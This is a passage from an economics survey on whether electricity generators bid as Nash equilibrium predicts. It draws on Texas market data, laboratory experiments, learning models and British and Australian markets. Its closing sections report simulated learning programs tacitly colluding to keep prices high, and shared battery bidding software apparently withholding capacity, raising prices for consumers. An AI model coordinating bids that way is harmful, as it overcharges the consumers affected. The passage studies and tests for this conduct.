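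The estimated contract positions raise a different concern, because the method places each one where the firm's offer crosses marginal cost and so assumes a markup of zero there. A firm that asked $5 too much for every megawatt-hour would appear to have a different contract position instead of a bad offer. Errors in the cost data also shift the inferred position. If the analyst's cost estimate is $2 too low for a firm that offers 40 MWh more per dollar, the inferred position is off by 80 MWh. If the firm's offer is nearly vertical, the same error barely changes the position. The method can therefore hide mistakes in the general level of a firm's offers, but it should not create the appearance of steepness, which is the main finding.

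### A supply function test of the same market

Sioshansi and Oren, in *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models*, studied the same auction without inferring contracts from offers. They assumed instead that a firm's day-ahead schedule equals its contract position, although Hortaçsu and Puller found that the gap between schedules and contract positions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 449 MW for Reliant. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, the findings they share are more credible. Sioshansi and Oren's data are also broader, covering all 24 hours of 340 days in 2002 and 2003.

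Sioshansi and Oren divided each firm's actual markup by its best-response markup, so a ratio of 1 means perfect bidding. Most of the smaller firms had markups several times too large, and some had markups hundreds or thousands of times too large. The extreme ratios mean little where the best-response markup is close to zero, but the direction is the same as in the other studies. Many small firms did not seem to want to take part. Texas required firms to offer to reduce their output by at least 15 percent of their schedule, but did not require them to offer increases. In 97 percent of periods, one electricity cooperative offered only reductions. In about a quarter of periods, another firm submitted a single offer at -$1,000, the lowest price the rules allowed.

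Among large firms, Reliant's markups on extra power were close to the best response over much of its offer. Its offers to reduce output were much too low, with markdowns up to 39 times the best response. Most firms shared this pattern, and Sioshansi and Oren think costs missing from the data, such as extra maintenance and charges for unused gas, may partly explain it. Their explanation contradicts what industry officials told Hortaçsu and colleagues. If Sioshansi and Oren are right, the larger savings in the right-hand column of the merger table are less reliable than those in the left-hand column. Calpine's markups were far too high, mainly because of its offers in the first three months of 2002.

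The studies disagree about TXU. Hortaçsu and Puller found that it sold less than a third of its best-response quantity. Sioshansi and Oren found that its markups on extra power were mostly 10 to 25 percent of the best-response markups, which should have led it to sell more than the best-response quantity. The studies cover different hours, use different contract positions and treat different plants as available, so it isn't clear which one is right. Sioshansi and Oren suggest that TXU may have kept its markups low because it feared the regulator, or because a sister company supplied 2.9 million customers at frozen retail rates. As with the PJM utilities, those customers would work like a contract position, and the low markups would then be rational for the group as a whole.

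Sioshansi and Oren also compared the three largest firms' offers of extra power with a supply function equilibrium among those three, keeping the smaller firms' offers as they were. They could not reject the hypothesis that the firms were playing this equilibrium, but their estimates were extremely imprecise. Halfway along Reliant's offer, its actual markup was an estimated 0.83 times the equilibrium markup, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7.8 to 9.4, so the test could not rule out a markup nine times the equilibrium one. For TXU, the interval ran from −22 to 24.

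Sioshansi and Oren's two tests are also in tension. Nash equilibrium requires exact best responses, and their earlier test rejected those for every firm, including these three. The later test probably fails to reject equilibrium only because it is too weak. It supports the looser claim that the equilibrium gives roughly the right size of markup for large firms.

Sioshansi and Oren cite a study by Niu, who found that prices for extra power were on average within 3.9 percent of those predicted by a supply function model with straight-line offers. When the operator was selling power back, actual prices averaged twice the predicted ones. Niu's model treated the four largest firms individually and the rest as a single bidder. So the equilibrium model predicted the price of extra power well, even though most individual firms in the same market were far from a best response over roughly the same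 period.

### Whether other markets look like Texas

Studies of bids elsewhere have had the same difficulty with contracts. Hortaçsu and Puller note that Wolak avoided it for one Australian generating company by obtaining that company's actual contract data. Sweeting's study of England and Wales, described earlier, assumed that contracts covered 80 percent of output and checked other values. Wolak and Sweeting both studied large generators, so their results don't show whether small firms elsewhere bid as badly as those in Texas.

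Hortaçsu and colleagues mention a comparable result from another industry. Goldfarb and Xiao fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to companies' decisions to enter American local telephone markets after these opened to competition. They found that managers' characteristics affected how sophisticated the firms were, and that more sophisticated firms were more likely to survive. Competition did not remove less sophisticated firms as quickly in Texas, where only one of the 12 firms had been sold by 2005.

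Firms also improved little with practice during the period studied. Hortaçsu and Puller found that firms' share of possible profits rose by about 3 percentage points every 100 days, and the later study found almost no change in firms' levels of reasoning over six months.

The data are more than twenty years old and come from an unusual market, in which the auction handled only power not already covered by contracts. A small firm could ignore the auction and still sell nearly all its power. In a market where most power is sold through the auction, a firm that submitted the same steep offers would leave its plants idle day after day, and its owners would presumably notice. The Texas results are therefore a better guide to side markets, such as those for balancing power or reserves, than to the main day-ahead auctions for which analysts most often build Nash-Cournot models.

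## Evidence from laboratory experiments

The Texas studies had to estimate each firm's costs and infer its contract position. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the costs, the demand curve and what each participant knows, so the Nash equilibrium is known exactly. Participants act as generating firms and receive their profits in real money. The experimenter can also change one rule and hold everything else fixed, which a regulator can rarely do. The drawback is that the participants are usually students who have only a few hours to learn how the market works.

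### From the guessing game to Cournot markets

The best-known laboratory evidence against Nash equilibrium comes from a guessing game rather than a market experiment. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked people to choose a number between 0 and 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best choice about 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on down to zero, the only Nash equilibrium. In practice, almost nobody chooses zero. According to *The p-beauty contest*, a tutorial on the game, choices cluster around 33 and 22, which correspond to one and two steps of reasoning.

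This result does not carry over directly to a Cournot market. In the guessing game, a player who expects others to choose high numbers should also choose a higher one, so a few naive players pull everyone away from the equilibrium. Cournot firms respond in the opposite direction. In the two-firm market used earlier, if one firm produces 2 GW too much, a rival that expects this cuts its own output by 1 GW, which cancels half the error. Offer schedules are more like the guessing game, because steep offers from some firms make steeper offers profitable for the rest. Limited reasoning should therefore reduce the accuracy of a supply function forecast more than that of a Cournot one.

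Cournot experiments usually keep the same sellers together for many rounds, and the results depend heavily on the number of sellers. Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), found some collusion with two sellers, output near the Nash level with three, and output at or above that level with four or five. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites several other experiments with a similar pattern. In one, by Fonseca and colleagues, output became more collusive as the number of sellers fell from six to four to two.

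Most of these experiments are short, but Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran theirs for 1,200 periods to check an earlier finding that markets which start out very competitive slowly become collusive. This happened with two sellers, but no market with four became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Nash level throughout. A firm that bids every hour completes 1,200 rounds in fifty days, so a two-firm electricity market has plenty of time to become collusive.

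California fits this pattern, since five large firms there earned roughly Cournot margins for most of the period Puller studied. Britain fits it less well, because margins there rose while the two dominant companies were losing market share.

### Forward contracts in the laboratory

*Competition with Forward Contracts* (Brandts, Pezanis-Christou and Schram, 2003) reports the most detailed of the electricity experiments. The participants were mostly undergraduates in economics, business and law at the University of Amsterdam. After five practice rounds against a computer, they played 25 rounds in fixed groups. Everyone knew the demand curve, p = 2000 − 27q, and every seller's costs. A seller's nth unit cost 2n² to produce, so marginal cost rose steeply, as it does when a power system runs short of cheap plants.

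Some groups had three sellers, some had four, and others had three sellers and two traders. In the groups with traders, each round began with the sellers offering units for forward sale. The traders bid for the whole lot, and the higher bidder bought it. The sellers learned how much they had sold forward in total and then decided how much more to produce for the spot market, where the winning trader resold the forward units. In half of the groups, sellers in the spot market chose quantities, as in a Cournot game, and in the other half they submitted offer schedules.

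The table gives total output per round, followed by the price in francs, the experimental currency. The observed figures are averages over the last ten rounds, and the prices follow from the demand curve.

| Market | Competitive | Nash-Cournot | Observed, quantities | Observed, schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers | 51 / 623 | 43 / 839 | 42.5 / 851 | 46.3 / 750 |
| Three sellers and a forward market | 51 / 623 | 45 / 785 | 46.6 / 742 | 48.8 / 683 |
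| Four sellers | 56 / 488 | 49 / 677 | 50.9 / 627 | 53.2 / 563 |

When sellers chose quantities, average output was between 99 and 104 percent of the Nash prediction, which Brandts and colleagues call remarkably close. But with a forward market or a fourth seller, the markup over the competitive price, a measure of market power, was about a quarter smaller than predicted. The statistical test was also weak. Its null hypothesis was that groups were equally likely to be above or below the prediction, and with six or seven groups per treatment, nearly all of them had to be on the same side to reject it.

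Average output was closest to the Nash level with three sellers, but this was partly luck. Six of the seven groups averaged 44.5 units, above the Nash level of 43. The seventh produced only 30.7, less than the 33 that would have maximised the sellers' joint profit, and this pulled the overall average down close to 43.

Nash equilibrium did better at predicting the effects of changes to the market. It correctly predicted that a forward market would raise output and that a fourth seller would raise it more. The second prediction depends on the rising costs, since a new seller adds low-cost capacity and a forward market does not. The predicted increases were 2 and 6 units, and the observed ones were 4.1 and 8.3. Without the collusive group, the increases are 2.1 and 6.4, close to the predictions, and output in all three kinds of market is between 1.5 and 2 units above the Nash level. Because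 this calculation drops a group after the data were seen, it does not count as a test, but it suggests that most groups competed a little harder than the equilibrium predicts, by a fairly constant amount. If so, a Nash model would correctly predict the effect of a reform even though its price was somewhat too high.

The last column matters most for real electricity markets, where firms submit schedules. In that column, the Nash-Cournot model overstates the markup over the competitive price by about 70 percent with three sellers, and by a factor of about two and a half in the other two markets. Theory also predicts more competition when firms offer schedules, so the gap is not evidence of irrationality. It shows how badly an analyst who models the wrong game can misestimate the markup, even with perfect knowledge of costs and demand.

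The sellers' forward sales were also close to the equilibrium, at about 7 units each instead of 6, but the traders' behaviour was not. Two traders competing for goods of known value should bid away all their profit, yet the winning bids were too low for that in every round. Traders earned an average of 2,617 francs when sellers chose quantities and 689 when sellers submitted schedules. The traders may have been colluding or allowing for the risk of a low spot price. Sellers responded by gradually moving output from the forward market to the spot market.

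Brandts and colleagues made total forward sales public to give the strategic effect of forward contracts the best chance of appearing. Selling forward gives a firm a strategic advantage only if its rivals see that it has done so and cut their output. The paper cites a theoretical result by Hughes and Kao that this effect disappears if forward positions are secret and firms have no risk to hedge. Real contract positions are often secret, so the experiment is better evidence that people respond to contracts they know about than that real firms sign contracts to gain this advantage.

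### Offer schedules and pivotal sellers

Brandts and colleagues could not derive a Nash equilibrium for their markets with schedules. *An experiment on supply function competition* (Bolle, Grimm and colleagues, 2013) tested supply function equilibrium directly and found that it described bidding well overall, with three exceptions.

Participants changed their bids when the experimenters altered the distribution of demand in ways that should not have mattered. A best-response schedule is already optimal at every level of demand, so a firm has no reason to change it when some levels become more likely. Participants may have concentrated on the demand levels they expected and paid less attention to the rest.

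The other exceptions concern quantities. When sellers were identical, they supplied less than predicted, which Bolle and colleagues interpret as tacit collusion. When sellers had different capacities, the larger one bid more competitively than predicted and the smaller one still supplied too little. Small firms in Texas also sold too little, which is usually attributed to a lack of skilled traders. That explanation is less natural in a laboratory, where the people running the small and large firms presumably have much the same education. In both settings, part of the reason could be that small firms have little at stake.

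Brandts, Reynolds and Schram (2014), in *Pivotal Suppliers and Market Power in Experimental Supply Function Competition*, varied demand and how capacity was divided among sellers. In some markets a seller was pivotal, and the 2011 working paper reports that pivotal sellers used their market power. This is evidence for the incentive that FERC's pivotal supplier screen is meant to detect. A seller who can see that buyers have no alternative can act on that incentive without working out an equilibrium.

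The observed behaviour was consistent with the range of supply function equilibria, but not with the single equilibrium selected by either of two methods for narrowing that range. It was also inconsistent with the unique equilibrium of a rival model, in which sellers make offers for separate units. The match with the range is weak support for the theory because the range is wide. The results are also less encouraging for forecasters, because an analyst who must give a regulator one price has to narrow the range somehow.

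Nash equilibrium can also mispredict the direction of a change. In the experiment reported in *Supply Function Competition, Private Information, and Market Power* (Bayona, Brandts and Vives, 2016), each seller had private information about its own costs. If sellers' costs tend to rise and fall together, as they do when all sellers burn gas, a high market price is a sign that a seller's own costs are probably high too. A rational seller should therefore raise the quantity it offers by less as the price rises, which makes its offer steeper than when costs are unrelated. Most participants bid roughly as predicted when costs were unrelated, but when costs were correlated, offers were no steeper on average, contrary to the prediction, apparently because many participants overlooked what the price implied about their own costs.

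By watching their profits from round to round, participants could discover how the forward market and the fourth seller changed their incentives. Correlated costs, however, require an inference that profits do not make obvious. I expect the same difference in real markets, though this is based on only a few experiments.

### Auction formats

Critics of uniform pricing have often proposed paying each seller its own offer instead, which economists call a discriminatory auction. In the four-firm auction described earlier, consumers pay $24,000 for 1,200 MWh when every firm offers at cost. If the operator paid each firm its own offer and no firm changed its offer, the bill would fall to $10,000. But firm A would then be giving its power away. Both A and B would do better to guess the highest price the operator will accept and ask for slightly less.

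In a laboratory experiment, Rassenti, Smith and Wilson (2003) found that discriminatory auctions made prices less volatile but kept them high (*Discriminatory Price Auctions in Electricity Markets*). Abbink, Brandts and McDaniel (2002) ran an experiment in which demand varied at random and some sellers had better information about it than others. They found no significant difference between discriminatory and uniform-price auctions in average prices or volatility.

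The two experiments disagree about whether the discriminatory format raises prices, but neither found the large saving one would expect if sellers kept offering at cost. That shared result is the important one for a regulator considering the change. It does not show that sellers find an equilibrium, because it requires only that they notice they are paid what they ask.

### Error, limited reasoning or tacit collusion

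The Amsterdam data contain clear cases of error. In five of the 45 groups, a member went bankrupt. Four of the five were sellers, and three of the bankruptcies came in the first two rounds. Sellers could easily go bankrupt by overproducing. If three sellers each made 25 units, the price fell to zero and each lost 11,050 francs, more than twice a seller's starting balance. Brandts and colleagues excluded these groups from their analysis and concentrated on the last ten rounds, because electricity traders are experienced. Both choices are reasonable, but they remove the worst mistakes and make the results look more like Nash equilibrium.

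Some errors persisted into the last ten rounds, when two of the seven groups with four sellers choosing quantities averaged about 58 units, more than the competitive 56. This can't be collusion, since every seller would have gained by producing less. But a seller making 14 of the 58 units could have earned only about 600 francs (about five euro cents) more per round by cutting back to 11.

The three-seller group that produced 30.7 units appears to have colluded tacitly. Its output stayed close to the cartel level for ten rounds, and random mistakes are unlikely to explain that. Two level-1 firms can also reach the cartel output by accident, as in the earlier example, but these sellers saw one another's output after every round and would soon have noticed that their beliefs were wrong.

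Limited reasoning is hardest to detect in late rounds, because a seller who has watched its rivals for 15 rounds can predict their choices without reasoning about how they think. It is easier to detect in first choices, where most players in Runco's experiment seemed to be at level 0. Limited reasoning is therefore most likely to matter just after a market opens or its rules change.

### Students and trading desks

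Students differ from professional traders in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Professionals have more experience, better software and far more money at stake; the Amsterdam students earned an average of €24.60 for sessions of two to four hours. But the students knew every seller's costs and the exact demand curve, which no trading desk does. Many were also studying economics or business, and in Texas a degree in one of those subjects was associated with more sophisticated bidding. An economics undergraduate might well be a better strategist than the career system operator who did the bidding for a small municipal utility.

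Direct tests with professionals are less common. *Market Power and Power Markets* (2002) describes experiments in which people from the electricity industry traded over the internet in simulated markets. When the simulation included a realistic transmission network, some of them clearly recognised the market power their location gave them and used it to keep profits near the monopoly level. Adding sellers did not necessarily increase competition. This contradicts the simple rule that it does, but a Nash model that includes the network could predict the same result.

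A general Cournot experiment provides less conclusive evidence. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two sellers than with three when participants could not communicate, but that the difference was not significant among managers. That non-significant result alone does not show that managers behave differently from students.

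Experiments cannot easily reproduce the worst bidding in Texas, whether the participants are students or professionals. The small firms there apparently gave the auction little attention because their staff had power plants to run, while laboratory participants have several hours with no task other than bidding.

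## Whether firms learn their way to equilibrium

Laboratory participants have a few hours to learn a market, while a generating firm may bid in the same market for years. If practice alone led firms to the Nash equilibrium, analysts could assume equilibrium without assuming that anyone is fully rational. Whether practice leads them there depends on how firms learn and whether the market stays the same for long enough.

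### Responding to last period's output

Under the simplest learning rule, each firm expects its rivals to repeat last period's output and chooses its best response. In the earlier market, with a price of 100 − 2Q and a cost of $40 per MWh, each firm produces 15 GW minus half of its rivals' combined output in the last period. Each firm's Nash output is 10 GW with two firms, 7.5 GW with three and 6 GW with four. The table shows each firm's output in GW when every firm starts 1 GW above its Nash output.

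| Period | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 9.88 | 6.5 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 10.06 | 8.5 | 11.06 |
| 5 | 9.97 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 10.02 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 7 | 9.99 | 6.5 | 0 |

Two firms converge to the equilibrium, three cycle around it forever, and four move further from it each period. When n firms each produce 1 GW too much, each firm's rivals together produce n − 1 GW too much, so it cuts its own output to (n − 1)/2 GW below the equilibrium. Each period therefore multiplies the gap by −(n − 1)/2, which is −½ for two firms, −1 for three and −1½ for four. Theocharis published this result in 1959, but Palander had published it in Swedish twenty years earlier, according to Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*.

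The gap cannot grow without limit, because output cannot be negative. In period 5, the four firms' best response is to shut down. Each then expects to have the market to itself and produces 15 GW, the monopoly output. Together they produce 60 GW, more than the 50 GW consumers would use if power were free, so they all shut down again. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more identical firms, almost every starting point leads to this cycle. The only exceptions are starting points where total output exactly equals the equilibrium total.

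Firms with different costs can end up in other cycles. One of Cánovas and colleagues' examples, converted to the units used here, has three firms with costs of $50 per MWh and one with a cost of $20, which gives a Nash price of $54. If all four start at zero output, the market ends up alternating between a price of $90, when only the cheap firm runs, and a price of zero, when all four do.

The example refutes the general claim that firms must reach an equilibrium if they keep best responding. But real trading desks would not behave like the firms in the example for long, because they would soon notice that they were making the same mistake about their rivals every period. The four-seller laboratory markets described earlier did not behave this way either.

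Fairly small changes to the rule restore convergence. Ibrahim et al. (2021) report that the equilibrium stays stable with many firms if each adjusts slowly enough. In the example, four firms converge if each moves less than 80 percent of the way to its best response, and ten converge if each moves less than 36 percent. If the firms take turns instead of moving together, any number of them converge, because each move brings the market closer to the peak of the single objective function that Hashimoto's shortcut uses. Puu and Panchuk (2009) find a similar result in a model of investment, where the equilibrium is stable if no more than two firms renew their capacity in the same period and wages are not too high.

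The four firms in the example also converge if each one's marginal cost rises by more than $2 per MWh for every extra GW, because a firm whose next plant is more expensive reacts less to its rivals. Differences between firms can also help them converge. If two of the four always produced 6 GW, the other two would converge as a pair. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may make the equilibrium more stable.

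Real power markets have some of these features, particularly rising costs, so convergence is plausible. But convergence also depends on how fast firms adjust and whether they move together, and a standard Nash-Cournot model includes neither.

### Adjusting output step by step

A firm may not know its best response, but it can find out whether a little more output would raise its profit. In another family of models, firms increase output when the marginal profit is positive and reduce it when it is negative. Ma and Tu (2012), in *Complexity of a Duopoly Game in the Electricity Market*, use the rule

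qᵢ(t + 1) = qᵢ(t) + αᵢ qᵢ(t) × ∂πᵢ/∂qᵢ,

where αᵢ is the firm's speed of adjustment. The rule stops changing output when no firm can gain from a small change, so a Nash equilibrium is a resting point. The firms may never reach it, however, if they adjust too fast.

Suppose the two firms in the earlier market start with equal outputs and use this rule. If a marginal profit of $1 per MWh makes a firm producing 10 GW add 0.3 GW, both firms settle at the equilibrium. If it adds 0.4 GW, they overshoot and end up alternating between about 6.4 and 11.9 GW each, so the price swings between $74 and $52. At 0.45 GW, output is chaotic. It follows an exact rule but never repeats, and a tiny difference in the starting point eventually leads to a very different path.

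Ma and Tu find the same sequence in a market with one coal company and one company using newer energy sources, where each firm sees its rival's output with a delay. When the second firm's adjustment speed is 0.2, the equilibrium is stable as long as the first firm's speed is below about 0.236. Above that, output alternates between two levels, then four, and becomes chaotic in places from about 0.306. At a speed of 0.348, output paths that start at 0.62 and 0.63 soon diverge.

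Ma and Tu also propose removing the chaos by adding a correction to each firm's output. But the correction depends on the gap between the firm's current output and its Nash output, so whoever applies it must already know the equilibrium that the firms were supposed to find.

These models have little empirical support. Ma and Tu assumed their demand, costs and adjustment speeds and did not compare the results with market data. In *Complex dynamics and chaos control of electricity markets with heterogeneous expectations*, Yang, Yang and colleagues add transmission constraints and firms that form expectations in different ways, which makes the market more realistic but also gives the analyst more behaviour to measure. Volatile electricity prices are not evidence of chaos, since weather and plant failures also make them volatile. A firm whose output swung wildly because it reacted too strongly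 could react less, but a model with a fixed adjustment speed does not allow this.

### Six years of a new British market

The best field evidence on learning comes from a small, newly created market. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, studied frequency response in Britain from November 2005 to October 2011. The grid operator, National Grid, must keep the system's frequency within 1 percent of 50 hertz, so it pays some plants to stand ready to change their output within seconds. Until November 2005, plants had to provide this service at a fixed price of roughly £1.70 per MWh. After that, owners submitted a price for each generating unit every month, and National Grid paid each unit it used the price bid for that unit.

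The setting suits a study of learning because nobody had bid in this market before, National Grid published everyone's bids, and demand and the set of participants were fairly stable for the first three and a half years. Changes in bids over that time are therefore unlikely to reflect changes in the market itself. The stakes were also high enough to matter. Drax, the largest seller, earned almost £100 million over the six years. It hired a trader for this market in 2006, and its revenue from frequency response more than tripled within a year.

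At first, some firms bid so high that they priced themselves out of the market, some followed others, and some did not change their bids for months. Drax's head of energy management recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". In a typical month, owners changed the bids of 40% of units, usually by £1 to £3 per MWh. The average price rose from £3.10 to £7.20 by February 2007.

The price then fell for two years. Two high bidders, Barking and Seabank, cut their bids sharply and took sales from Drax, which then cut its own. Drax tried a higher bid for two months at the end of 2007 and lowered it again when no other firm copied it. From June 2009 the price stayed between £4.30 and £5.10, and the remaining changes in bids were small. The market had taken about three and a half years, or 42 rounds of bidding, to settle down.

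Doraszelski and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting the next month's bids. In fictitious play, a standard learning model, a firm expects its rivals to bid as they have in the past and chooses its best response. The researchers varied the weight given to recent months. They also let firms be unsure how strongly National Grid would react to a higher price and estimate this from the data available at the time. The table shows the average error in the predicted market price, in pounds per MWh.

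| Model of the firms | March 2007 to May 2009 | June 2009 to October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to last month's bids, still learning about demand | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Respond to all past bids equally, still learning about demand | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium, still learning about demand | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Nash equilibrium, demand known | 0.53 | 0.17 |

While the price was falling, the best learning model's error was about half that of the full Nash model. More than half of the improvement came from dropping the assumption that firms had correct beliefs about their rivals, and the rest from dropping the assumption that they knew the demand for their services. Once the price had settled, Nash equilibrium did nearly as well as the best learning models. Doraszelski and colleagues did not try to fit any of these models to the first 16 months, when firms were experimenting.

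The good fit in the later years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had no independent data on the cost of frequency response. They estimated it from the later bids by assuming that firms made no systematic mistakes in those years, and they acknowledge that a good Nash fit there may not be surprising. In Texas, by contrast, researchers calculated costs without using the bids. The estimated frequency response costs do look reasonable, averaging £1.40 per MWh, a little below the old fixed price, which presumably included some profit. The comparison for the falling-price period is more persuasive, because all the models use the same cost estimates.

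The learning rule that fits best is close to the one that fails with four Cournot firms, but it probably works here because a firm's best bid depends only weakly on its rivals' bids. In the demand model that Doraszelski and colleagues estimate, a unit that raises its bid by 1 percent loses about 1.6 percent of its sales. Its owner's best markup depends on this sensitivity and on the owner's market share, and rivals' bids affect the markup only by changing that share. The ten largest firms included one with 24 percent of the revenue and several with less than 5 percent, so for most of them the effect was small. Learning could be much harder in a congested energy market, where one firm's offer can completely change another's best response.

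Firms also had little reason to hurry. Most of the largest firms bid 14 to 24 percent away from their best bid in hindsight, but this usually cost them only 1 to 5 percent of their profit. RWE, which rarely changed its bids, lost about £768,000 over six years, perhaps not enough to pay for a full-time employee. As in the two-firm market, large errors persisted because firms lost little by making them. The price stayed above its later level for years, so National Grid paid more. Society lost little, however, because the plants had similar costs. Providing the service cost an average of £1.318 per MWh, compared with £1.313 at the Nash equilibrium.

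Tacit collusion is an alternative explanation for the high early prices, but the researchers found little sign of it. Different firms' bids showed no general tendency to change together, and the collusive arrangements the researchers tested implied negative costs.

It is unclear how the figure of three and a half years applies to other markets. If learning depends on the number of rounds, firms that bid every hour could settle in two days, but if it depends on how fast firms hire traders and change their procedures, they could also take years. The smaller Texas firms had hourly auctions and barely improved over many months, which suggests that many rounds alone are not enough. This uncertainty is a problem for regulators, who mostly use equilibrium models to predict the effects of rule changes and usually want to know about the first few years.

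### What simulated bidders learn

Researchers can also replace the firms with computer programs and let these learn. In such an agent-based model, each program controls one firm, submits offers to a simulated market and adjusts them according to the profit it earns. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions pay. In a simple version, it keeps an estimate V(b) of the profit from each bid b that it may submit. After bidding b and earning π, it updates the estimate to

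V(b) + a[π − V(b)],

where a, between zero and one, is the learning rate. It usually submits the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

Such a program needs no information about its rivals, but the researcher has to choose the learning rate, how often the program experiments and which bids it may submit. For more elaborate programs, which also use past prices and take future profits into account, the researcher must also choose how far back the prices go and how much weight future profits get. These choices can determine the result. With a high learning rate, one lucky hour can change a program's behaviour. If a program stops experimenting too early, it may never find a better bid.

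*A comparison of Nash equilibria analysis and agent-based modelling for power markets* (Krause, Beck and colleagues, 2006) compared reinforcement learning with the Nash equilibria of the same market with transmission limits. The learning programs behaved differently depending on whether the market had one equilibrium or several, and the paper also examined how sensitive the results were to the learning settings. Agent-based models therefore do not remove the problem of multiple equilibria. An analyst who predicts a price with such a model partly chooses among the equilibria by choosing the starting point and the settings.

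Even when the programs converge to a Nash equilibrium, it may be an equilibrium only among the bids they were allowed to submit. If they can choose only a markup on cost, for instance, they cannot test whether shutting a plant would be more profitable. Newbery (2012) raises this objection in *The robustness of agent-based models of electricity wholesale markets* and checks it for two common kinds of markup model. The outcomes of both remained equilibria when firms could use other strategies, but an analyst using a different model has to repeat the check.

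In some models, firms with very little information are guaranteed to get close to equilibrium. *Iterative bidding in electricity markets* (Cherukuri and Cortés, 2017) presents a bidding rule for generators that know only their own costs, their own bids and how much the operator asks them to produce. With suitable step sizes, their bids come as close as desired to an efficient Nash equilibrium, in which the cheapest combination of plants meets demand. But the model has no capacity limits on plants, and this equilibrium is certain to exist only if every location with a generator has at least two. Firms in such a market have little market power. The guarantee therefore covers learning to compete at cost, which is easier than learning how much output to withhold.

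Simulations can also disagree with experiments on people. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated auctions with programs that use no-regret learning, so in the long run each program does about as well as if it had always made the best single bid in hindsight. Average prices were consistently lower when the operator paid each firm its own bid than when it paid everyone the same price. This agrees with their theoretical result that the worst equilibrium is cheaper for buyers when firms receive their own bids. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, however, paying people their own offers did not produce large savings. Learning programs may not be a good substitute for human traders, although they are becoming a more realistic model of bidding as firms automate it.

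### Learning to keep prices high

Programs that learn well do not necessarily reach the single-hour Nash price. Suppose each of the two firms in the earlier market can produce either 7.5 GW, its share of the cartel output, or 10 GW. As before, each earns $225,000 an hour if both choose 7.5 GW and $200,000 if both choose 10 GW. If they choose differently, the firm producing 10 GW earns $250,000 and the other earns $187,500. In a single hour, 10 GW is the better choice whatever the rival does.

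A program that remembers past hours may instead learn to restrain its output. If its rival responds to any increase by producing 10 GW from then on, raising output gains the program $25,000 once and loses it $25,000 in every later hour. Restraint is then worthwhile if the program puts at least half as much weight on the next hour's profit as on this hour's. Two such programs could keep the price at $70 instead of $60 without communicating, and neither would be making a mistake.

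Researchers have found behaviour of this kind in simulated consumer markets. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, ask whether it also occurs in electricity markets. They simulated four competing generators, each run by a learning program, on a network with seven locations and fixed demand. After each round, each program received its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' bids. In some cases the programs kept prices above the competitive level in ways that looked like tacit collusion, although nobody had told them to collude.

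High profits alone would not show collusion, since two level-1 firms also charge the cartel price, but only because they misjudge each other. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore apply three tests. First, they force one program to maximise its immediate profit and check whether the others cut their bids to punish it, then gradually return to their old bids. Second, they retrain the programs with little memory and little concern for the future, which should make collusion harder. Third, they let the programs abandon their learned strategies and best respond in turn. Under collusion, the first to deviate should gain initially but end up worse off than before. In some of their simulations, prices were high but the tests did not clearly point to collusion.

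These experiments show that tacit collusion is possible, but not how common it would be. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted their network from one designed in an earlier study to allow strong collusive equilibria. Other researchers have used the same general method, in which several programs learn at once, to approximate Nash equilibrium bidding. Eschenbaum and Greber's simulated households, described earlier, ended up very close to a Nash equilibrium. So it would be wrong to generalize that learning algorithms collude or that they compete.

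### Shared bidding software in Australia

There is now evidence from a real electricity market, but it concerns a different cause of high prices. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Their owners commonly use software to calculate and submit bids, which can change every five minutes. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known, so competing owners often use the same program.

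Bids from the same provider's batteries tend to move together. This proves little, because similar programs would react similarly to the same news. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the bids maximized each owner's profit or the combined profit of all owners using the same software. He estimated the value to each battery of saving its energy for later, lowered some of its bids that were above the market price to that price, and recalculated the outcome. Suppose that selling more in the evening would earn a battery's owner $1,000 but, by lowering the price, cost other owners using the same software $1,500. An independent owner would sell more, while a bidder that gave all these owners' profits equal weight would hold back.

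The batteries withheld capacity during the evening peak, as if the software gave other customers' profits about the same weight as the owner's. This happened only when one software provider ran more than roughly 30 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market-clearing level. Above about 70 percent, a single owner usually dominated the provider's capacity, leaving too few cases for an informative test.

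Eschenbaum's checks rule out several innocent explanations. Unmeasured costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the behaviour. The pattern was strongest in bids submitted within fifteen minutes of delivery, when price forecasts were accurate, so hindsight does not explain it. He also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries that used different software but were similar in number and size. None explained the bids as well as the group that shared a provider. However, the study infers the software's behaviour from bids and does not establish whether anyone designed it to protect other customers' profits.

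The effect was modest. A typical battery's restraint raised the regional price by $1.28 per MWh, and Eschenbaum puts the total cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars. The estimate holds all other bids fixed, so it does not show what prices would be if every battery competed independently. The cost could grow because Australia is adding batteries quickly.

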